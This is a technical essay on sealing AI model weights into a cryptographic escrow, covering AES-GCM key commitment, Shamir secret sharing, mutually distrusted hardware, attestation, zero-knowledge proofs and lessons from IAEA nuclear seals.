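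The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually remove the need for segments. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit counter, which would have room for the whole file in one message. The new version's other limits are still under discussion. Even if segments were no longer required, they would help locate damage, because a single bad byte would spoil only one of them.

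### Why the ciphertext must open under only one key

Authenticated encryption returns an error when someone uses the wrong key, provided the person who made the ciphertext was honest. But someone who knows two keys can build an AES-GCM ciphertext that opens without an error under both and gives different contents under each.

AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a long string of random-looking bits, S, and computes C = P ⊕ S. Another key K′ gives another string S′, so decrypting C with K′ gives P′ = P ⊕ S ⊕ S′. This is normally noise, and the tag is supposed to expose it. Ignoring some details, the tag T of a ciphertext with blocks C₁ to Cₙ is

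T = s + C₁h^(n+1) + C₂h^n + … + Cₙh²

where s and h depend on the key but not on the ciphertext. (The addition and multiplication are of a special kind for 128-bit blocks.) A cheat who knows both keys can write this formula for each of them and require the two tags to be equal. That gives one equation. The cheat leaves one block of the ciphertext open, fills in all the others and solves for it. In the 2 TB example, one 16-byte block in each of the 30 segments would be enough. By giving up 480 bytes, the cheat could make the whole deposit open under a second key, although under that key it would contain only noise.

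The second version can also be meaningful. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds AES-GCM ciphertexts that open to a different valid file under each of two keys, in formats that include PDFs, Windows programs and medical images. By the formula for P′, a stretch of ciphertext that is meaningful under one key is noise under the other, so the two files have to occupy different parts of the ciphertext, and the software that reads each file has to skip the rest. A 2 TB ciphertext could presumably hold two models of a little under 1 TB each.

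Kampanakis and colleagues describe a version of the attack that a dishonest depositor could use. Many storage systems encrypt a file under one key and then encrypt that key separately for each user. An adversary could give two users different file keys, and the same ciphertext would then decrypt to different contents for each. In an escrow, every beneficiary would hold the same ciphertext with the same hash, but some would have shares of a key that decrypts it to the model and others would have shares of a key that decrypts it to junk.

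A cheat has to design the ciphertext to fit a second key from the start, because finding such a key later would take about 2^128 attempts for even one 128-bit tag. If the witnesses have recorded the hash of the weights, the beneficiary would notice the fraud on opening the deposit, but by then it might have no way to get the right key.

Cryptographers call the missing property key commitment. Bellare and Hoang define it through a game in *Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption*. The adversary must produce two sets of inputs, each containing a key, a nonce, associated data and a plaintext, that have different keys but encrypt to the same ciphertext. A scheme commits to its key if no adversary can feasibly win. AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 and OCB all fail. In a stricter version of the game, the adversary wins if the ciphertexts match and any of the four inputs differs.

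The standard fix is to store an extra value, computed from the key, with the ciphertext. The computation is chosen so that nobody can find two keys that give the same value or recover the key from it. Decryption recomputes the value and stops if it doesn't match. Albertini and colleagues analyse a general form of this fix. Kampanakis and colleagues give an efficient version for a relative of AES-GCM, with a 256-bit value that takes three extra AES operations per message. In the example, that adds 90 operations to the roughly 125 billion needed for the weights. Bellare and Hoang instead change how GCM computes its tag, which doesn't lengthen the ciphertext.

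A separate value probably suits a sealing session better, because the witnesses can copy it into the log and later use it to test the key shares. It also fixes the contents, because the script has already fixed the nonces and associated data, and with those set, a given ciphertext and key can decrypt to only one plaintext.

CryptoTensors gives AES-GCM with 256-bit keys as an example encryption algorithm. A session that used CryptoTensors with AES-GCM would need to add a commitment to the master key and to each tensor's key. The signature at the front of the file would not help, because it is made by the developer, who is also the party that might cheat.

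### Reading the hashes into the record

Once the encryption has finished, the log-keeper assembles a list that identifies everything the session has used or produced. A suitable model already exists for AI files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that lists a model's weights, settings and related files, gives the hash of each, and puts one digital signature over the whole list. For a sealing session, the list would need to include:

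- the hash of each input file
- the hash of each encrypted segment, with its nonce and associated data
- the key-commitment values
- the hash of the encryption software
- the hashes of r_D and r_B

The operator hashes the list and reads the result aloud, which is 64 characters long if the hash function is SHA-256. The witnesses can compute the hashes of the encrypted segments on their own laptops, because the ciphertext isn't secret. They have to rely on the machines that read the plaintext for the hashes of the input files.

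They should compare all 64 characters. If they checked only the first eight, a cheat would need about 4 billion attempts to find a different list that produces the same eight, which is easy for a modern computer. Everyone then signs the list, on paper and digitally. In the OMS format, the signature identifies a model's publisher to users. Here the witnesses' signatures matter more, because the beneficiaries already know who the developer is and want to know what their own people saw.

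The signed list prevents a later dispute over which drive was the right one. It also protects the developer, because a beneficiary that damages its copy can't plausibly blame the developer if the file no longer matches a hash that the beneficiary's own witness signed. The main drawback for the developer is that the hash of the weights would let anyone with a stolen copy confirm that it was genuine.

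### Splitting the key and testing the shares

The machine now splits K. To make five shares with a threshold of three, it picks two random numbers a and b and forms the curve

f(x) = K + ax + bx²

with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number larger than any possible key. The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Any three points determine such a curve, and K is its value at x = 0. Two points reveal nothing about K, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both of them. This method is called Shamir's secret sharing.

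A faulty or compromised machine could hand out five random numbers, and the holders wouldn't notice until they tried to open the deposit. The witnesses should therefore insist on a test while K still exists. A separate machine rebuilds the key from shares 1, 2 and 3, then from 1, 2 and 4, and then from 1, 2 and 5, and checks each result against the key-commitment values in the log. If all three match, the curves from the tests share the same points at x = 0, 1 and 2. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so all five shares lie on the same curve and any of the ten possible groups of three will rebuild the key. The testing machine doesn't need access to the weights, but it holds the key during the test and must be wiped with the others.

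Next, a machine decrypts the whole ciphertext with the rebuilt key and hashes the result. If the hash matches that of the input file, the key shares can be used to recover the original file from this ciphertext. This takes another 17 minutes and is probably the most valuable test of the session, because it would catch an ordinary software fault that might otherwise stay hidden until the beneficiary needed the model. Beneficiaries could test small samples in later years, but this is the last easy opportunity to test the whole file. A machine that had been tampered with could still report a false match.

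A share is about as long as the key and fits on a smart card or a slip of paper. Each holder takes one away in an opaque, numbered envelope, and the log-keeper records the share's hash. The holder can later check in private that the share is unchanged by hashing it on an offline device. Everyone else has to trust the holder's report of the result.

### Wiping the machines and sealing the drives

After the tests, the machines may still hold the weights, the key and all five shares. Ideally, they have no permanent storage of their own and work only in memory, which loses its contents within seconds or minutes after the operator cuts the power. Deleting files from a drive isn't enough, because the data usually stays there, and solid-state drives keep spare copies that ordinary software can't reach.

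The developer may want to shred every part of the hardware that touched the weights, while the witnesses may want to keep the machines so that experts can examine them if a dispute arises. The parties could compromise by destroying any parts that keep data without power and locking the rest away under seals from both sides. The log would list the serial numbers of the destroyed parts and the numbers of the seals.

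Wiping the key mainly protects the developer, since a key left in a machine could let someone open the deposit early. It also creates a risk for the beneficiaries, because nobody can correct a bad key share afterwards. The script should therefore require the operator to keep the power on until every witness has signed off on the tests.

The drives with the ciphertext go into numbered tamper-evident bags. The witnesses photograph each bag and sign across its closure. Whoever takes the bag signs a receipt, which begins the chain of custody. The input drive goes back to the developer. No courier should carry more than two of the key shares.

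### What custody still has to protect

The bag around a ciphertext drive is useful only until the beneficiary has checked the drive's contents, which takes a few days at most. Once the beneficiary gets the drive home, it copies the segments to its own storage, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the signed list. Anyone who later wanted to pass off another file as the original would have to find one with the same hash, which would take about 2^256 attempts. The beneficiary can repeat the check every year and transfer the file to new drives before the old ones wear out.

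Having several copies also solves most of the problem of loss. If five beneficiaries each have a 5 per cent chance of losing their copy over ten years, and the losses are independent, the chance that all five disappear is about 1 in 3 million. Unlike the drums of uranium that nuclear inspectors monitor, ciphertext can be duplicated and its identity confirmed from a string of 64 characters, so a camera in the vault where a beneficiary keeps its copy would add very little.

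Physical custody still matters for the input, the machines and the key shares. The developer has to guard the input against theft. The witnesses also have to watch it if they tested the model on one computer and will encrypt it on another, unless they trust the machines that hash it. The machines need protection from the moment the parties finish inspecting them until the session ends, because no file hash would reveal that someone had replaced a chip overnight. The key shares need protection for as long as the deposit lasts. Only the envelope or the safe can reveal that someone has copied a share, because copying doesn't change its hash.

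Distributing the ciphertext is a serious risk for the developer, because it can never recall the copies, and the secrecy of the weights then depends entirely on the key shares and the cipher. The developer may prefer to keep one or two copies in a guarded vault and give the beneficiaries only the hashes. A beneficiary could use the hashes to check that it had received the right file, but not to get the file. After the events of June 2026, a beneficiary would probably insist on holding its own copy, at least if the vault were in the United States.

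### Choosing algorithms for a long deposit

Anyone with a copy of the ciphertext can keep it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already doing this with intercepted data. In an escrow, they wouldn't need to intercept the file, because the developer would give it to them.

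The encryption of the weights themselves looks safer. Bozhko lists AES-GCM among the methods that should resist this strategy even if the attacker later gets a quantum computer. The best general quantum attack on a 256-bit key would still need about 2^128 steps.

Public-key algorithms are more worrying. They let anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the sender encrypts a file with AES, encrypts the AES key with the recipient's public RSA key, and sends both. An escrow could use the same technique, called key wrapping, to send shares to holders who can't attend. But someone who had collected enough wrapped shares and could break RSA would obtain the AES key without attacking AES.

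RSA's security depends on how hard it is to factor the public key into its two large primes. In September 2026 the factoring record was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, which gives about as much security as a 74-bit AES-style key, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*. Then *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number, found on 19 September with Anthropic's model Claude. Eisele reports that this took ten days on many graphics chips, equivalent to about 30 years on one. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind made 1024-bit keys cheaper to attack, according to Kovacs (2026).

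These results don't threaten the 2048-bit keys in common use. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says that ordinary computers can't break them. By the usual conversion, these keys provide about 112 bits of security, so breaking one would take very roughly 2^38, or 270 billion, times as much work as factoring Lu's number.

But the records only cover published attacks. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but it recommends moving to NIST's post-quantum standards. These are public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers, so the weaknesses are probably in older public-key methods. RSA-wrapped shares would therefore be a poor choice for a deposit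 sealed in 2026 that must stay secure until 2036.

The natural replacement for key wrapping is ML-KEM, one of the NIST standards. Its security relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, finds the attack hopelessly impractical for now. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve and advises users to choose the highest security level, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

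*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants users to be able to swap algorithms. This helps an escrow only partly, because the parties can replace a signature method but can't withdraw a ciphertext or a wrapped share that someone has already copied. They therefore have to choose their encryption algorithms cautiously at the start.

The simplest precaution is to avoid public-key encryption and give each holder a share in person. Shamir's method doesn't depend on any unproved mathematical assumption, so faster computers won't help someone who has too few shares. Some extensions that let holders verify their shares against published values are less safe. In one standard version, a quantum computer could calculate the key from those values. If the parties must send a share electronically, they could wrap it with both ML-KEM at its highest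 security level and an unrelated post-quantum method, so that an attacker would have to break both.

The developer could protect the weights in a similar way by encrypting the ciphertext again with a different cipher and an independent key. In the example, this takes another 17 minutes, and the second layer needs its own key commitment and shares.

The signed list is easier to protect over the years. Someone who broke the signature method in 2036 could forge a list with false hashes, but it would conflict with the paper copies that the witnesses signed in 2026. The log-keeper can also record every hash with two unrelated hash functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, so a forger would have to find a false file that matches both hashes.

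## Choosing equipment when neither side trusts the other

The session works only if the machines do what their screens show, which a witness cannot confirm by watching them. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a machine supplied by the other. A machine from the developer could display the scripted commands while encrypting random noise, and one from the beneficiaries could encrypt the weights correctly while also leaking them.

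A machine rigged to help the beneficiaries would need to leak only the 256-bit key, rather than the 2 TB of weights, because they will get the ciphertext anyway. A hidden radio transmitter could send the key in a fraction of a second.

Inspecting the machine gives only limited assurance. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Cankaya describes sabotage during manufacture that alters only the chemical treatment of the silicon and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He also writes that three decades of arms-control research have produced only extremely simple electronics that both sides trust.

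### Using one machine and dismantling the rest

Spare machines make destructive examination practical. One side supplies n machines that should be identical, the parties draw one by lot for the session, and the other side takes the remaining n − 1 apart. If the supplier has tampered with one machine, the chance that it is the one drawn is 1/n. No known source proposes this for AI weights.

Suppose the developer supplies the machines and has doctored d of them, and that an examination exposes a doctored machine with probability q. The developer succeeds undetected if the lot falls on a doctored machine, which has probability d/n, and the examiners miss the other d − 1:

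P = (d/n)(1 − q)^(d−1)

Doctoring more machines improves the developer's chances in the draw but gives the examiners more to find. The table shows the developer's chance of success if it chooses the best number of machines to doctor, d.

| Chance of exposing a doctored machine (q) | Best chance with 10 machines | Best chance with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% (1 doctored) | 1% (1 doctored) |
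| 0.3 | about 15% (3 doctored) | about 1.5% (3 doctored) |
| 0.1 | about 39% (9 or 10 doctored) | about 4% (9 or 10 doctored) |
| 0.01 | about 91% (10 doctored) | about 37% (99 or 100 doctored) |

The developer also has to consider the chance of exposure. Cankaya uses a model from cryptography in which a cheat gives up once the probability of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If the developer doctors one machine in ten, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The examiners catch it 81 per cent of the time if q is 0.9, but only 9 per cent of the time if q is 0.1. At the lower value, the risk of exposure deters the developer only if exposure would hurt it more than success would help it.

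These figures assume that the supplier can't predict the draw or touch the chosen machine afterwards. The parties could make the draw with the same exchange of hashed random numbers they use for the key. The figures also assume that the examiners' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful, because ten copies of one trick will tend to fool the same laboratory in the same way. If the examiners recognise the trick either in every machine or in none, a developer that doctors all ten succeeds with probability 1 − q. For q = 0.3 that is 70 per cent instead of 15, and for q = 0.1 it is 90 per cent instead of 39.

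Even perfect examiners can't reduce the risk below 1/n, because they never examine the machine that does the work, and one modified machine is enough to cheat in a sealing session. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about data centres: random inspection works well against a cheat who has to modify many devices, but not against one who needs to modify only one.

The parties can raise q by using simpler chips. Harack and colleagues note that older chips with a single layer and much larger components can be imaged reliably, though they are slower. The loss of speed would probably be acceptable in a sealing session, though hardly in a data centre. A chip that encrypted 20 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours for the 2 TB file.

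### Encrypting the file on two rival machines

The beneficiaries can better protect themselves against a false ciphertext by supplying the second machine, which repeats the encryption with the same key and nonces. If the two ciphertexts match bit for bit and the beneficiaries' machine works correctly, the ciphertext is correct even if the developer's machine was built to produce a false one.

Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that monitoring networks use two or more independently designed systems to compute the same commitments. They also consider adding a third system from a credible outside party. A mismatch between two systems shows only that something went wrong, but a third system makes it possible to see which one disagrees with the others.

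Adding machines makes fraud harder but leaks more likely. Suppose each machine has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With two machines, a false ciphertext gets through only if both are compromised, which has a probability of 0.25 per cent. But one compromised machine is enough to leak the key, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 9.75 per cent. With three machines, the probabilities are about 0.01 per cent and 14 per cent. Machines that share parts or code don't fail independently, so Cankaya wants each side's equipment to come from separate supply chains and run different software.

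A mismatch can also expose the weights. AES-GCM encrypts a file by XORing it with a random-looking string S, which is the same on both machines. If the beneficiaries' machine secretly encrypts a file of zeros instead, its output is S. Anyone who obtains both outputs can then XOR them to recover the weights without the key.

Both ciphertexts should therefore stay inside the machines' enclosure until they are shown to match. If they differ, the operator should destroy both and start again with a new key. The parties should also limit the number of restarts, because each deliberate failure can signal one bit to the machine's maker, as Cankaya points out.

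### A guarded enclosure with one-way links

Cankaya's 2026 architecture shows how machines from rival sides could handle secrets together. It was designed for monitoring data centres, so using it for sealing is an adaptation. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because both rely instead on optical parts that are simple enough to inspect.

A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end. A fibre splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that incoming light divides into copies of the same signal. An inspector can check the join with a microscope. Guards and sensors monitor the enclosure, and nothing leaves it unless the rival machines produce the same output.

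For a sealing session, the parts could fit together as follows:

1. The developer's drive sends the weights through a one-way link into a shielded enclosure.
2. A splitter passes the same light to both sides' machines, so the drive can't show them different files.
3. Each machine encrypts the file and compares its ciphertext with the other's.
4. If the ciphertexts match, one copy leaves through a gateway that the developer controls. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the timing or the light itself.
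5. A splitter behind the gateway returns a copy to the beneficiaries' machine, which checks that the gateway changed nothing.

Sealing is easier than monitoring in one respect. With a fixed key and fixed nonces, every bit of the ciphertext has only one correct value, which leaves no room for hidden messages. AI models' answers, by contrast, vary slightly, and a cheat could hide data in that variation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that about 40 megabits a second could be smuggled out of a cluster of 200,000 chips this way, enough to steal a 1 TB model in under three days.

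Stray signals are a much bigger problem for sealing than for a data centre. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep secret radio, sound and power-line signals below kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. That may be good enough for a data centre, where a cheat needs to move a lot of data. During sealing, a leak of one bit per second would reveal the whole key in just over four minutes, and the encryption takes 17 minutes. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter where one side's equipment handles the other's secrets. But that equipment may fill only three server racks, so guards can protect it with extreme care.

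Deterrence is also weaker for a sealing session than for a monitoring treaty, because a developer passing off a false deposit has to succeed only once, while a state cheating on a treaty has to go undetected through years of random checks.

Cankaya describes the architecture as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their related network gateway to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts. So far they have only simulated the gateway in software.

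### Attested hardware instead of inspectors

Supporters of confidential computing would rely on evidence from the chip itself, called an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this approach for companies that run models on other people's computers. A protected part of the chip runs a program whose memory even the operating system can't read. The chip also disables debugging tools in that part.

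In a sealing session, the developer would publish the encryption program. The beneficiaries would read it and compile it themselves to confirm its hash, as operators of key ceremonies do with their signing software. The chip would then sign a statement that this program had read a file and written a ciphertext, giving the hash of each. Anyone could check the signature from abroad.

The advantages of this approach are that no foreign official or machine comes near the weights, and the developer could seal every new version without arranging a meeting. It also fits the way developers may come to protect their models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, where even its own staff can't read them directly. Handing a plaintext copy to a sealing session would then weaken that protection,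 and an approved program inside the hardware would be the natural way to make the deposit.

Attested hardware could also control who opens the deposit. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September. To use a model, a program requests a one-time challenge from a key broker and responds with attestations from the processor and, where required, the AI chip. If these satisfy the approved policy, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this program can read it. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

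This is less attractive to a beneficiary that fears losing access. The standard controls where a model may run but doesn't show that the encrypted file contains the right one. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the program must also renew its permission regularly, and stop serving and wipe the key if the permission lapses. If the broker were under US jurisdiction, an order like that of June 2026 could stop the renewals. To avoid that, the beneficiaries would have to run the broker themselves.

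The *Agentic AI Foundation* article also warns that attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the approved program can export the weights, so can the attested copy. Reviewers could probably confirm that a short encryption program has no such function.

The chip itself is harder to trust. Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on commercial chips. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature could come from the chip or from someone who has extracted its signing key. In a sealing session, the developer has the most time alone with the chip and is also the party the beneficiaries need to check. Harack and colleagues add that NVIDIA didn't design the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The main suppliers are also American, so a beneficiary worried about the US government might not want to rely on their signing keys.

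The beneficiaries could solve part of this problem by buying the chips themselves, at random and without saying what they were for, and guarding them until the session ends. Anyone trying to cheat would then have to get past the guards as well as the chip's defences. But this brings back the inspectors that attestation was supposed to replace.

### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of observation

The developer could also encrypt the model alone and prove afterwards that it had done so correctly. It would publish a hash h of the weights, the ciphertext C and a key commitment v. It would then prove that it knows weights W and a key K for which

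Hash(W) = h, Enc(K, W) = C and Com(K) = v

without revealing W or K. The beneficiaries would need no witnesses and wouldn't have to trust any chip. They could check the proof on their own computers, probably in seconds. A proof received in 2026 would remain good evidence even if someone learned to forge such proofs in 2036. The developer would still have to show separately that W was the promised model and that the key holders had good shares.

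The difficult part is producing the proof. There seems to be no published estimate of the time needed to prove the encryption of a weights file, but figures for related tasks give an idea of the scale. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes up to 554 seconds on one graphics chip to commit to models of up to 13 billion parameters, in a form suitable for later proofs. At that rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about a day. In another test cited in the paper, a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to and prove 1.1 GB of data, so 2 TB would take about ten days at the same rate.

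These estimates leave out the encryption. The file contains 125 billion AES blocks, so to finish within a month the developer would have to prove about 48,000 of them a second. Most proof systems use whole-number arithmetic, whereas AES substitutes and rearranges bytes, so each block takes many steps to prove. A cipher designed for such proofs would take fewer steps, but these ciphers are newer and cryptographers have tested them less, which makes them a poor choice for a deposit that must stay secure for a decade. The developer could spread the work over many computers, because each block can be proved separately.

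A partial proof would take much less computation. Cankaya, who treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" for monitoring data centres, shows how much random samples can establish. The developer could divide the file into 2 million pieces of one megabyte and let the beneficiaries pick 3,000 at random for it to prove. If all the proofs were valid, the beneficiaries could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.1 per cent of the file was wrong. But 0.1 per cent of the file is 2 GB, and a developer could probably ruin a model by spoiling less than that. The developer could add error-correcting data so that the beneficiaries could repair a small amount of damage, but it would also have to prove that it had computed this data correctly.

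Proofs about what a model computes are improving quickly, and they could show that the public service runs the same weights that are in the ciphertext. The earlier estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer seems to count a separate proof for every token. Xia and colleagues report that one system needs only 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 result of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. In August 2026 the company Attestable reached 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, according to Xia and colleagues. noze reports that Attestable's system rounds the model's matrix arithmetic to integers and handles at most about 16,000 tokens at a time.

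*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern running AI systems, still rates such proofs as needing research and development because they take so much computation at frontier scale. That seems right for a model with 2 trillion parameters, but Attestable's result suggests the rating may soon be out of date. Proofs of encryption may take longer to become practical, because much of Attestable's speed comes from methods designed for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks, and AES has only tiny ones.

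### The developer's fear of theft

Zero-knowledge proofs would suit the developer best, because the plaintext would never leave its computers. Until they are practical, witnessed sealing requires the developer to do roughly the opposite of what security guides recommend. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises developers to restrict weights to authorised personnel, store them on secure servers and keep them encrypted. For the sealing session, the developer has to decrypt a complete copy near foreign officials, some of whom may work for intelligence services. If the developer accepts redundant encryption, a foreign machine also reads every byte.

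A session could give many potential beneficiaries an opportunity they would not otherwise have to steal the weights. The beneficiaries might reply that a capable state could steal them anyway, and Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts didn't believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by such a state. But many potential beneficiaries have much weaker intelligence services. A poorly guarded session could also help a third country that had recruited one of the witnesses.

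The possible losses are unequal too. If the deposit is false, the beneficiaries lose their insurance, but if someone steals the weights, the developer can never get them back. The risk of theft also grows with every new version, because each one needs another session. If each session carried a 1 per cent risk, ten would carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent.

The developer can reduce this risk, at a price:

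- **Keeping people away from the plaintext.** The witnesses can guard the enclosure from outside and never need to see the weights. They then depend even more on the equipment.
- **Mixing the inspection teams.** Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. This makes it harder for one spy to act alone, but it does little if all the beneficiaries are working together.
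- **Drawing the foreign machine by lot.** The beneficiaries supply ten copies, and the developer uses one and dismantles the others. If a leaking machine had a 15 per cent chance of getting through, and the enclosure independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing to contain the leak, the combined risk would be 1.5 per cent. The beneficiaries have to pay for ten machines and reveal how they built them.
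- **Destroying the foreign machine on site.** Nobody can then carry out weights hidden in its memory. But experts can't examine it later if there is a dispute.
- **Sealing an older model.** Theft does less damage once the developer has a better model, but the deposit is worth less to the beneficiaries as well.

A developer could also refuse to let any foreign machine read the plaintext. It could supply ten of its own machines, let the beneficiaries choose one and examine the rest, and add attestation. This removes most of the theft risk but leaves the beneficiaries with the odds in the table, or worse if the examiners tend to miss the same trick. They might accept those odds from a developer with a reputation to lose, but probably not from one whose government had ordered it to cheat.

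## Seals, cameras and inspectors in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has decades of experience monitoring items on the premises of parties it can't simply trust. It leaves seals and cameras for months in buildings that belong to the states it is checking, whose skilled engineers have plenty of time alone with the equipment. The agency monitors uranium and plutonium, so any lessons for the witnessed sealing of AI weights are drawn by analogy.

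### Measuring once and guarding the result

Inspectors start with the operator's accounts. They count the fuel rods, assemblies or containers at a facility, which shows whether whole items are missing. To find out whether part of an item is missing, they weigh it or measure its radiation, usually to within a few per cent. A state could also remove tiny amounts over a long period, so inspectors send samples to laboratories that measure them to within 1 per cent, according to the IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

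For material in bulk, such as uranium powder, the agency draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If it is larger than the errors can explain, either someone has made a mistake or material has left the facility. The method works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places at once.

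Measuring is slow, and some items are too radioactive or too well enclosed to measure often. So after inspectors measure an item, they enclose it, seal it and often point a camera at it. At the next visit they check the seal and the pictures instead of the contents. If the container is the same and nobody has opened it, the earlier measurement still holds, and the agency has kept its continuity of knowledge.

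Any mistake in the first measurement also carries forward. If an inspector mistakes lead for plutonium and seals the container, finding the seal intact a year later will not expose the error.

### How large the system is

In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The latest available count of inspectors' time in the field is from 2023.

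| Year | Seals verified | Cameras | Field visits | Days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 28,200 | 1,133 | 1,983 inspections | – |
| 2021 | 27,900 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 26,000 | 1,376 | 3,136 verifications | 14,302 |
| 2024 | – | – | over 3,150 verifications | – |
| 2025 | over 24,000 | nearly 1,400 | nearly 3,000 verifications | – |

The 2009 figures come from the handbook, the 2021 figure from an IAEA article on a new seal, the 2023 figures from an IAEA summary, and the 2024 figure from an IAEA report to its General Conference. The later counts of visits probably include more than formal inspections, so they aren't comparable with the 2009 count.

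In 2023 about 39 inspectors were in the field on an average day. The agency visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024. If inspectors spent about as many days in the field as the year before, each location got an average of about ten inspector-days. The agency therefore has nobody on site most of the time and depends on its equipment.

Witnessed sealing would need a tiny fraction of this. A deposit with five key shares and a few machines and drives might use 20 or 30 seals.

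### Seals and how inspectors check them

An inspector who returns to a sealed container must check that the seal is the one the agency attached and that nobody has opened it. How the inspector can check this depends on the type of seal.

The traditional seal is a copper and brass cap, which the agency has used since the 1960s. The inspector passes a wire through the container's fastening and snaps the cap shut over the ends. The cap's inner surfaces have random scratches and smears of solder, which the agency records before it issues the seal. On the next visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. The agency issued and checked about 16,000 metal caps a year, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016).

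The metal cap is cheap and quick to attach, but comparing scratches by eye takes a lot of work, and the result comes only after the inspector has left. If the seal turns out to be counterfeit, the host will have had unsupervised access to the container in the meantime.

The newer field-verifiable passive seal removes this delay. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, is no larger than a coin, and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. The inspector uses a handheld device to read the unique patterns etched into its parts. The device also stores reference photographs and records who attached the seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023, and in 2025 it was still gradually replacing the metal cap, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

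A third design, COBRA, replaces the wire with a cable of many thin optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut fibres form a pattern of bright dots, which a camera records. The pattern should be the same on later visits. A newer version also has reflective particles scattered through the plastic body. According to Fournier, the agency used about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically together with metal caps.

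The agency seals underwater containers with bolts that contain a random arrangement of metal discs, which an inspector reads with ultrasound. A separate pin breaks if someone tries to remove the bolt, but the discs remain readable, so the inspector can still identify the seal.

These passive seals can show that someone opened a container but not when, whereas electronic seals keep a log. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of light around a loop of fibre about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The loop can be more than a kilometre long. Switches and a fine wire mesh protect the housing, and if someone breaks in, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its records. The handbook describes a backup battery that powers this erasure and lasts about ten years.

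An electronic seal's log is so detailed that the agency can let the operator's staff attach the seal, and inspectors later compare the log with the declared activities. A successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

The sealing session reconstructed earlier ends with the ciphertext drives in tamper-evident bags and the key shares in envelopes. Two simpler IAEA devices are closer to these. The first is an adhesive seal, a tape that nobody can peel off without damaging it, which the IAEA handbook restricts to temporary uses of 24 hours or less. The second is a plastic container for shipping samples to a laboratory. It has a random swirl pattern from moulding, and once the lid is pressed on, the laboratory has to cut the container open to get the sample out. By these standards, a bag is good enough for a courier flying home with a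 ciphertext drive, but a key share that has to stay secret for ten years needs something much better than an envelope.

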